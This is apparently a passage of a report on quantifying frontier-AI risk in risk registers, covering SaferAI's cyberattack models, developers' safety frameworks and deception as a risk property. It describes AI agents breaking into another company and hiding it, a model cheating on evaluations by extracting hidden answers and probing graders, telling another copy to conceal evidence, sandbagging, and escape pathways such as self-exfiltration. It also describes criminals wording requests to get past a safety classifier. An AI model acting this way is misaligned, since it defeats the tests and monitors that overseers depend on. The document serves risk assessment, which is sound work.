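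In practice, testers also can't tell from the name of a harm what to test. For "deaths", a tester could examine a model's knowledge of viruses, its hacking skill or its medical advice. Meta gets its tests from the scenarios under each outcome. For two of its cyber outcomes, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% in every category needs no harder tests. Otherwise, Meta tests it on realistic networks with standard defences, or on large real-world code bases.

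The results of such tests are also difficult to convert back into harm. Meta's example of its criteria for models that need biological or chemical safeguards is a score of at least 80% refusals or safe responses on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attack. Meta doesn't explain how many more people would be at risk if a model scored 70%. Krook and colleagues can derive their figure of one in a million by simple division because there are statistics on road accidents and reasonable estimates of how often cars encounter pedestrians. Frontier developers have little comparable data on AI-enabled attacks, so they can't work out from a limit on deaths which test score is good enough.

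The broad label can also make an entry look complete when it isn't. Every possible death belongs under "deaths", but the 3.97% in the worked case covers only the two fatal scenarios the staff thought of. Meta acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. A harm entry should list the causes included in its rating, so that a reader can ask about the others.

### Harms that accumulate

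Some harms don't come from a single event. Ziosi and colleagues name biased outputs that increase inequality as one of the risks of frontier AI. Privacy can also be lost through many small disclosures. SB 53 excludes such harms from its definition of catastrophic risk by requiring a single incident. Meta leaves harms that "unfold gradually" to other safety processes, though it says they remain serious. These limits are reasonable for rules about catastrophes, but a company's whole register needs a place for gradual harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes risks to fundamental rights among its types of risk.

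Suppose employers use a model to screen job applications from 400,000 qualified women a year, and it rejects 12% of them, compared with 10% of equally qualified men. That is 8,000 additional rejections a year, but no single rejection is the incident, and most of the women would never learn of the disparity. Because the harm is already happening, a probability is of little use in this entry, and the developer needs to know the amount of harm instead.

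The entry can record the gap in rejection rates, the number of people affected, the trend and the gap at which the owner must act, but it also needs a baseline. If human recruiters had a gap of four percentage points, the model's gap of two would have halved the harm, although it would still be unfair. The permitted frequencies in the Quantitative Risk Norm suit this kind of entry better than a yearly chance of disaster, because they already cover frequent minor events such as frightening a pedestrian.

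Getting the numbers may be the hardest part, because the developer often doesn't know whom the employers rejected. An owner inside the developer would need its customers to agree to share their results. A privacy entry could record how much personal information the system keeps, for how long, and how many people a tester could identify by combining it. The privacy limit should be cautious because a developer can't take back information that has already spread, though it can correct a biased model for future applicants.

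Catastrophic harms can also develop gradually. One risk that Meta considers too poorly understood to include yet is a loss of human oversight, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skill to supervise it. When a system malfunctions, they may no longer be able to intervene effectively. A developer could track this by planting errors in an AI system's work and recording how many its human reviewers catch each year.

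## Entries defined by a threat scenario

Meta uses threat scenarios to derive tests from outcomes, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to write them. A register can also make each scenario an entry. In the worked case, this gives three entries with annual risks of 3%, 1% and 2%. Each is within the developer's 4% limit, but the overall annual risk is 5.9%.

### The parts of a scenario

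A full description of a scenario has six parts. For the hospital attack, with some further invented detail, they could be:

| Part | Hospital entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group |
| Motive and resources | Wants a ransom; has about ten experienced hackers, several months and up to $1 million |
| Access to the model | Paid accounts on the public service, with requests worded to get past the classifier |
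| Steps | Finds a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, breaks in, spreads to clinical systems and encrypts them |
| Target | A hospital whose backups are on the same network |
| Harm | Patients die because treatment is delayed, and the hospital loses money |

Each part affects either the rating or the response. A reader needs the access route to tell whether the request classifier or weight security is the relevant mitigation, and the detail about backups to estimate how long the hospital would be out of action.

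The scenario of the break-in at the outside company has no attacker, so its description has to start with an event. For example, an employee gives the internal agent a long task, and the agent finds that it could finish faster by using a system it has no permission to enter. The entry would record the agent's task and permissions instead of an attacker's motive and resources.

NIST's register guidance covers most of these parts under other names. The latest revision, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), describes how to document scenarios based on the potential impact of threats and vulnerabilities on an enterprise's assets. The threat corresponds roughly to the actor and the steps, the asset to the target, and the impact to the harm.

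Two differences matter for an AI developer. NIST's guidance covers the assets of the enterprise that keeps the register, and the hospital isn't one of the developer's assets. A developer that followed the guidance literally might record the lawsuit and the damage to its reputation, but not the deaths. NIST also has no separate element for access to a model. The nearest is "vulnerability", which NIST admits can refer to a specific flaw or a method of compromise. In the hospital scenario, the word could mean the flaw in the hospital's software or the weakness in the developer's classifier, and only the developer can fix the classifier.

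The FAIR Institute promotes financial measures of cyber risk. Its response to drafts of the NIST guidance, *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, complained that NIST listed the elements of a risk without coherently defining a scenario, and recommended building each scenario around a loss event. This is good advice for AI registers too, because a loss event such as "criminals shut down a hospital and patients die" either happens within the year or doesn't, while "criminals use the model for hacking" has no natural end point.

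### Splitting an attack into steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify scenarios of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

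They define each scenario by its actor, its target and its "vector", the type of attack. They rate actors on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Level one is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and the criminal group in the table above would be level three. They assume that the actor and vector determine the attacker's intent, and that the target determines the strength of the defences.

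The risk of a scenario is its expected economic damage per year, the product of four factors:

Risk = number of actors × attacks per actor per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline without significant help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they assume ten criminal groups that each launch 200 attacks a year, a success rate of 6.4% and damage of about $0.8 million per success. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in damage a year. Recovery costs $650,000 per successful attack, and the ransom adds an average of $165,000, because they assume that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each.

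The success rate is the most complicated factor, so the model splits it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and copying data out. A tactic becomes a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The model sometimes leaves out defence evasion, or sets it to 100%, because an attacker's skill at hiding already affects the other steps' chances of success and would otherwise count twice.

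There is no obviously right number of steps. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test, and they show where an attack is most likely to fail. But Murray and colleagues point out that experts often have a good idea of how frequently states break into a certain kind of network without knowing how they do it. If experts have to estimate each method separately, they will miss some, and different experts may picture different attacks. The SaferAI team therefore stops splitting a step when there are data on its result but not on the mechanism behind it.

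### Combining the steps

If s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each step, the probability that the attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after the first is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition only on the previous step, since an attacker who has completed it must also have completed the steps before it.

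In the ransomware baseline, the best estimates include 65% for moving through the network, 90% for collecting data, 90% for controlling the malware from outside and 80% for the final encryption. These four multiply to 42%. The overall probability of success is 6.4%, so the remaining steps have a joint probability of about 15%, and most attacks fail at one of them.

If an attacker can try two independent methods, A and B, and needs only one to work, the probability of completing the step is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). If a deceptive email has a 30% chance of working and exploiting a software flaw has a 20% chance, the attacker gets in 44% of the time. If trying one method rules out the other, the model treats the step as a choice between them.

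The developer in the worked case could derive its 3% for the hospital in a similar way. Suppose that criminal groups make ten attempts a year, and that in each one the group has a 20% chance of getting useful help past the safeguards. If it does, it has a 30% chance of breaking into a hospital, then a 25% chance of reaching clinical systems, and then a 20% chance of causing a disruption long enough to kill someone. Each attempt therefore has a 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.3% chance of causing a fatal disruption. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one fatal disruption in a year is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%.

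Groups that can get past the safeguards are probably better hackers than average. If the staff had used the break-in rate for all criminal groups, perhaps 15%, they would have mistakenly halved their risk estimate.

SaferAI's models leave out the first of those four steps, gaining access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access, because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of frontier models in 2025. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. A developer's register needs that factor from the start, because two of the four mitigations in the worked case, the classifier and account screening, affect the hospital scenario only at the access step.

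### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The next task is to estimate how AI changes each factor. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes an earlier version of this work, argues that such estimates must at first rely heavily on expert judgement. Nuclear regulators in the United States also use expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

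Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, picked five, and assigned one benchmark to each risk factor. They then asked experts, in effect, "If this is the hardest task an AI can solve, what is the value of this factor for attackers who have that AI?"

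Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each had to give 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. An estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again.

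This was too much work to repeat for every scenario, so for the other eight the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's estimates, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts to produce a range of possible annual damage. Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert keeps that person's optimism or pessimism consistent across the factors.

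A benchmark can be only weakly related to the step it is used to measure. For ransom negotiation, the team used Cybench because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files, though the team concedes that neither of its two benchmarks is ideal. Skill at cryptography puzzles is poor evidence of skill at extortion, however precise the score.

### What the models found

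In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of October 2025 raised the risk above the baseline. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. An AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks would raise the risk further. No single factor caused most of the change across the scenarios, so AI seems to help attackers with both the number and the quality of their attacks.

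The team had chosen only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven increases are weaker evidence than they look. The two decreases, for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The narrower ranges cut off some of the highest values, which lowered the average even where the underlying judgement had barely changed.

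The estimates are very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario with 2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of getting into the network ranged from 18% to 93%, and their estimates of the number of criminal groups ranged from about 4 to 58 (both ranges leave out the top and bottom 5%). Human experts estimated much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups gave similar probabilities but very different estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

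Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the comparisons between scenarios and factors more useful, but these also need checking because eight of the nine models rely on simulated experts. The models also leave out improvements in defence and may underestimate rare attacks that do extreme damage.

The results are also out of date. In October 2025 the leading models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking, so the estimates for an AI that solves every task are probably the better guide now.

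It can also be hard to decide where an entry ends. In one of the nine scenarios, a small group steals passwords and sells them to other criminals. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords for ransomware or something else. The team modelled the theft in detail and made a rougher estimate of one later use. A register could instead link the theft to a separate ransomware entry, but its keeper would then have to make sure the two entries did not overlap.

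### Too many scenarios

Suppose a register distinguishes four actors (amateurs, criminal groups, states and the model itself), three access routes (the public service, stolen weights and internal use), five targets (hospitals, power grids, water suppliers, banks and other companies) and three attack types (ransomware, data theft and sabotage). That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 scenarios. Adding a fifth actor would add 45 more, while separating large targets from small ones would instead double the original 180 to 360.

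If the owner of each entry spent one day a quarter on it, 180 entries would take 720 working days a year, more than three people's full-time work. With SaferAI's method, each expert might have to give 9,000 estimates. A developer could drop combinations that make little sense, such as an amateur stealing the weights of a closely guarded model, but dozens would remain. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which is unsurprising given this workload.

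One solution is to model a few representative scenarios. Murray and colleagues reduced 560 possible combinations of actor, target and attack type to nine by favouring attacks that were common in the past, and by removing unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and cases where they expected little help from AI. This biases the selection towards familiar attacks. They acknowledge that it could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm, but think this acceptable over 12 months. The selection also makes the total hard to estimate, because someone has to decide how many unmodelled attacks each of the nine represents.

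The UK government publishes a National Risk Register of emergencies that could seriously affect the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones, and rate its likelihood and impact. This suits emergency planning because a country that can cope with the worst plausible flood can usually cope with a smaller one.

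Recording only the reasonable worst case suits an AI developer less well. Suppose the 3% for the hospital consisted of a 0.3% chance of an attack that closes several hospitals for weeks and a 2.7% chance of a smaller attack that kills a few patients. The register would give the risk as 0.3% and omit the more likely deaths, so the developer would need a second entry, or at least a note, for the smaller attack. People can also disagree about which worst case is "reasonable", and a developer has a motive to call an inconvenient scenario far-fetched.

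A developer could also group scenarios that share a step. Grouping the 180 scenarios by access route would give three entries of 60 each. This would make ownership easier, because one team could own every scenario that starts with stolen weights. It would also help the developer combine probabilities correctly. Suppose there is a 2% chance a year that a state steals the weights, and a 50% chance that it then attacks a power grid, which gives the 1% in the worked case. Suppose there is also an independent 50% chance that it attacks a water supplier after the theft. Treating the two scenarios as unrelated gives a 1.99% chance of at least one attack. But both require the theft, after which the chance of at least one attack is 75%, so the correct figure is 2% × 75%, or 1.5%.

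Grouping scenarios by a shared step hides how they differ after that step. An entry for "stolen weights" could cover both a bank robbery and a blackout, and a single rating for the two wouldn't mean much. With enough grouping, the entry describes a source of risk rather than a scenario. Grouping is still probably the best of the three methods for a developer's own register, if each entry lists the worst few scenarios in the group with a rating for each.

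### Detail and false precision

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. Each added detail lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, but can also make the scenario easier to imagine. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario was a special case of the first group's.

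Multiplying the steps should correct for this, but it can introduce an error in the other direction. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues give no probability to routes missing from their models. If a hospital attacker could also bribe an employee, and nobody included that route, the calculated risk would be too low.

Small differences in the probability of each step also compound along a chain. Nine steps with a 70% chance each give an overall probability of 4%, while nine steps at 80% give 13%. Few experts could say with confidence whether 70% or 80% was right for a given step, yet the choice more than triples the result. A board could easily mistake "4.0%" in a register for a measurement.

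Defenders of scenario entries reply that a vague entry depends on the same guesses but leaves them unwritten. Someone who rates the risk of cyberattacks on hospitals as "high" must have some idea how many groups would try and how often they would succeed. Murray and colleagues add that a claim that risk will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times more damage and the damage doesn't rise, people know to review the model.

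They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but he would have found it hard to object as specifically to a rating of "high".

The reply gives a good reason to write the guesses down, but not to state them to decimal places. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and documenting the assumptions behind each estimate. A register could do this and keep the individual steps. If the staff in the worked case thought the hospital risk was between 1% and 10%, the entry should give that range next to the best estimate of 3%. The developer's 4% limit falls inside the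 range, so its managers would have to decide whether to improve the safeguards without knowing whether the risk was above the limit.

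## Entries defined by a property such as deceptive behaviour

A developer rates a scenario using tests of what its model can do, and those tests assume that the model did its best, which a model that tends to deceive may not have done. A property entry records a tendency of this kind. The one in the worked case, "acts outside its authorised scope and conceals it", covers the break-in at the outside company, and its rating of 2% a year is within the developer's 4% limit. But if the model has also concealed how good it is at hacking, the ratings for the hospital and the power grid are also too low, and the property entry doesn't show this.

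### No harm and no attacker

A rater can't judge the severity of deception without asking what the model might deceive people about and what would follow, because deception isn't itself a harm. A model that bluffs in a card game hurts nobody, but a model that lies about which files it has deleted could cause a company to lose its records.

Safety engineers also find deceptive behaviour hard to classify. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. It gives deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, as an example of a hazardous event, but also calls it a hazard. "Hazard" seems the better fit, because a model can have a disposition for years without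 anything happening. The paper also discusses whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event when it might cause billions of dollars of damage, when somebody could foresee deaths, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. The definitions don't settle this, so whoever keeps a register has to attach an event to the property, such as "the agent enters another company's systems without permission and hides it".

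A model can also show such a property without a hostile user. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face without any outside attacker directing them.

The rater therefore has to count tasks instead of attackers. If the developer's internal agent carries out 200,000 tasks a year and one in ten million ends in a break-in, that gives the 2% in the worked case. A test of 1,000 similar tasks would almost certainly find no break-ins, so finding none would provide very little evidence about whether the rating was right. Testers can look for more common behaviour that might lead to a break-in, such as ignoring a restriction, but they then have to estimate how often that behaviour leads to a break-in.

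### Cause and modifier

In a risk register, a property can be a *cause* of harm, as when an agent breaks into a company and hides the evidence. It can also be a *modifier* that changes the ratings of other entries, either because the model did worse in tests than it could have or because its safeguards work less well than they appeared to in testing.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Secret changes to a bank's payment software would be a cause of harm. Mislabelled transcripts could be a modifier if a developer was using them to decide whether another model was safe, since the errors would carry over into that model's entry. The simulations show that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

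When the property is treated as a cause of harm, the rater needs to estimate the probability of a harmful event within the year. When it is treated as a modifier of other ratings, the rater needs to estimate the probability that the evidence is misleading and how far the other ratings would move if it were. A property entry with a single rating can cover only one of these roles, and it will usually be the cause, because the form is for recording a level of risk.

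### Deception in the EU's code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) shows how easily the roles get mixed up. Its safety chapter mentions deception in at least five places:

| Part of the code | How deception appears | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | An ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | Possible cause |
| Model propensities | A tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive | Possible cause |
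| Loss of control | One of the things from which the risk may emerge | Cause |
| Harmful manipulation | A way of distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Cause |
| Model evaluations | Something for testers to minimise, for example sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) | Modifier |

The repetition makes sense because capabilities and propensities are sources of risk in the code, whereas loss of control and harmful manipulation are two of its four specified systemic risks. One source can contribute to several risks.

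A developer that turns these lists into rows could end up with four entries that all mention deception, and a tester might offer the same result as evidence for each, even though the people being deceived differ. A model may write convincing lies for a political campaign, at the campaign's request, without hiding anything from its developer, and a model that hides its own actions from its developer may be useless at political persuasion. The developer should specify in each entry who is deceived, and about what, before anyone attaches a test to it.

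The passage on evaluations applies most widely because it covers the tests for all the systemic risks, including cyberattacks and weapons. The code's descriptions of those two risks don't mention deception. A developer that recorded deception only under loss of control and harmful manipulation would miss its effect on the other two risks.

### OpenAI's Research Categories

OpenAI lists two properties of this kind, sandbagging and "undermining safeguards", among its Research Categories, which are separate from its Tracked Categories. It defines each as an "ability and propensity", so its framework for capabilities also covers what models tend to do. The other three Research Categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

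The potential responses to these two properties mostly affect other entries. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI would find a test that overcomes it or use a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. Suppose a developer's threshold on a hacking test is 50% and its model scores 45%. If the developer concludes that the model may be holding back up to ten points, it has to treat the score as 55%, which is over the threshold. If a model tends to undermine its safeguards and has a High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category, OpenAI would require the case for the safeguards to hold up despite that tendency. OpenAI explains that some Research Categories cause no direct risk themselves but could weaken the safeguards against Tracked Category risks, which is close to a definition of a modifier.

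OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, describes sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming". The framework itself defines it more broadly, as any significant difference between a model's responses in tests and its performance in real conditions. That would include a model that refuses dangerous requests in tests but grants them afterwards. The broader definition is better for a register because a developer can misjudge safeguards in the same way as capabilities.

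Keeping modifiers off the main list is defensible, since they have no severity of their own. But the responses apply only once someone has discovered the property, and don't cover cases where it is merely suspected. A developer that copied only the Tracked Categories into its register would also have no row, and so no owner, for the risk that its tests were misleading.

Elsewhere in the framework, the absence of a property counts as protection. OpenAI could defend a deployment by claiming that the model has shown few signs of "deception or scheming". The evidence for that claim comes partly from the model's behaviour under observation, and a deceptive model would try to behave well when observed. OpenAI could also claim that the model can't take harmful actions because its permissions don't allow them. That claim is less vulnerable to this problem because a developer can check permissions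 without trusting the model.

### Google's capability test for misalignment

Google avoids part of this problem by assessing capability first. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, took only an exploratory approach to misalignment and had no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, merges misalignment with the risks of automated AI research and adds a formal threshold called the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level.

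A model reaches this level if its situational awareness and stealth are good enough that, without further mitigations, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness is the model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it operates in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight.

Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the residual risk of misalignment, based on the model's capabilities, its propensities and the mitigations in place. Google can accept the risk if the mitigations are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause significant harm. The assessment also covers high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's security infrastructure, and may lead to extra safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

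There is a good argument for testing capabilities before dispositions. Capabilities are easier to test, and if a model can't get past basic oversight, its developer doesn't need to know whether it would try. A weak model is also unlikely to succeed in hiding what it can do, so the capability test is most trustworthy when the model is far below the level.

The test is least reliable near the threshold, where a model may be just capable enough to do badly on purpose. It also focuses on undermining human control, so it could miss clumsier misconduct. An agent that broke into another company and left an obvious trail might fall below the threshold for stealth, but the other company would still suffer the loss. A register that used Google's threshold would need another entry for such cases.

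### From a disposition to a list of pathways

To make a disposition ratable, Anthropic lists what a model with that disposition might do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) considers misaligned actions that a model takes autonomously and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk from Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025 was "very low, but not fully negligible".

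Anthropic (2025) based the assessment mainly on Claude Opus 4. The general evidence about the model's capabilities and propensities gave strong reassurance about pathways to harm that required it to work reliably and undetected for a long time, but less about others. Anthropic therefore considered, for each pathway, how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, its propensities, the chance of detection, or factors specific to that pathway.

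The pathways in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much one disposition can cover:

- **Safety research.** The model quietly does poor work across safety research, or sabotages particular projects.
- **Future models.** It leaves hidden flaws in code that would help later misaligned models, or corrupts their training data.
- **Escape from control.** It copies itself to outside computers and operates there, or keeps running unauthorised inside the company.
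- **Other organisations.** It undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

These eight pathways are much better entries than "deceptive behaviour" because a rater can ask how likely each one is, a security team can look for unauthorised copies of the model, and a research manager can check for sabotaged experiments.

The list can change between reports, however. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, also had eight sabotage pathways and a heading for others. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview listed only six pathways, again with a heading for others. A reader who compares ratings between reports has to check whether the list has changed as well as the model. "Other pathways" is also awkward to rate, because it covers pathways nobody has described.

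The pathways treat a property such as deceptive behaviour as a cause of harm, but Anthropic also has to account for its effect on the evidence for other claims. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 separately claims that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its own alignment. If that claim were false, the reassuring test results behind the other claims would be much weaker evidence.

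The August report depends even more on a claim of this kind. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. It then treats the lack of evidence for severe hidden misalignment as a reason to think such misalignment is rare. For misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations, Anthropic considers the probability very low but is only somewhat confident that it could prevent the harm. The low rating therefore comes mostly from the probability estimate, which depends on the model being bad at hiding things.

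METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). However, it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't exist when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, so the register should record which ratings date from before release.

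According to the ai.rud.is blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" by August. A register could record that change in one line, but its owner would need the claims behind the rating to know how to respond.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a property of the model, its tendency to cheat, affected a capability figure. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the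 hidden tests used to grade its work.

The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and both come from the same model doing the same tasks.

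None of the three treatments is clearly correct. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it didn't use. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. The right choice may also depend on the entry. Extracting the hidden answer shows little about software engineering, but for an entry about hacking it is evidence of the capability itself.

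Although its main measurement had failed, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This judgement seems reasonable, but a register that recorded only "below Critical" would omit the failed measurement.

Sandbagging would make a capability look smaller than it is. Cheating can distort the measured capability in either direction, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a safety margin. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A property entry should therefore give the setting in which testers observed the behaviour, much as a capability entry gives the agent software they used.

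### When the bad behaviour disappears

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave differently during the test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Recognising a test isn't deceptive, and the model may still behave as usual. But the same test result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use at the end of such a run than at the start.

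This also complicates the evidence that training can remove a bad property. Feakins and colleagues cite work by the same two organisations that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the remaining scheming could count as residual risk. But if the model had learned to recognise the tests, some of the improvement might not carry over to real use, and the true residual risk would be higher than the test rate.

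METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. In some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If later models showed much less visible misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

A falling count of incidents in a register is therefore ambiguous. Suppose an agent misbehaves 100 times in a quarter and the monitors catch 40% of the cases, so the register records 40 incidents. The next quarter it records only 10. The agent's behaviour may have improved, with 25 cases and the same detection rate, or it may have misbehaved 100 times again while the monitors caught only 10%. The developer can estimate the detection rate by planting examples of misbehaviour and counting how many the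 monitors catch, though a model may find ways of hiding that the planted examples don't include. METR thinks that checking whether models have merely become better at evading monitors requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which normal pre-release testing doesn't provide.

### Concealment in the worked case

Suppose the developer's staff think there is a 10% chance that concealment has hidden the model's real capability. If it has, each of the three scenarios is three times as likely as the register shows. The hospital attack then has a 9% chance, the power grid attack 3% and the break-in at the outside company 6%. The chance of at least one event is 1 − (0.91 × 0.97 × 0.94), or about 17.0%. Weighting the two possibilities gives

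0.9 × 5.9% + 0.1 × 17.0% ≈ 7.0%

The same calculation for each entry gives:

| Entry | Rating without the adjustment | Rating with a 10% chance of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits software flaws | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Deaths | 3.97% | 4.7% |
| Economic loss | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Hospital | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Power grid | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Outside company | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Acts outside its authorised scope and conceals it | 2.0% | 2.4% |

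The adjustment pushes only the entry for deaths over the 4% limit. The possibility of concealment adds 1.1 percentage points to the overall risk, but the property entry rises by 0.4 points because it covers only the outside company scenario. Someone who looked only at the property entry would conclude that the property adds little risk.

The 7.0% is also an average of two cases. The risk is about 17.0% if the model has hidden its capability and 5.9% if it hasn't. A manager deciding whether to pay for better tests needs to see both figures, because the tests could show which case the developer is in.

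Suppose a new test exposes the concealment 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance of concealment falls from 10% to 0.02 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2%, and the overall risk falls to 6.1%. Every rating in the register goes down, even though the model and its safeguards have not changed.

The 10% is a guess, and the developer has no record of past cases from which to calculate it. If the staff could say only that the chance was between 1% and 30%, the overall risk would be between 6.0% and 9.2%. The decision about deaths is easier, because a 0.4% chance of concealment is enough to put that entry over the limit.

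## How the unit decides which mitigations attach to an entry

A mitigation lowers a risk only if it acts on the path to the harm. In the worked case, each of the four mitigations acts on just one scenario. The request classifier and account screening can stop criminals who want to use the public service against a hospital, but not a state that has stolen the weights and needs no account. Weight security makes that theft harder, and monitoring acts on the break-in at the outside company.

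| Entry | Request classifier | Account screening | Weight security | Monitoring of internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Economic loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Power grid | – | – | Yes | – |
| Outside company | – | – | – | Yes |
| Acts outside its authorised scope and conceals it | – | – | – | Yes |

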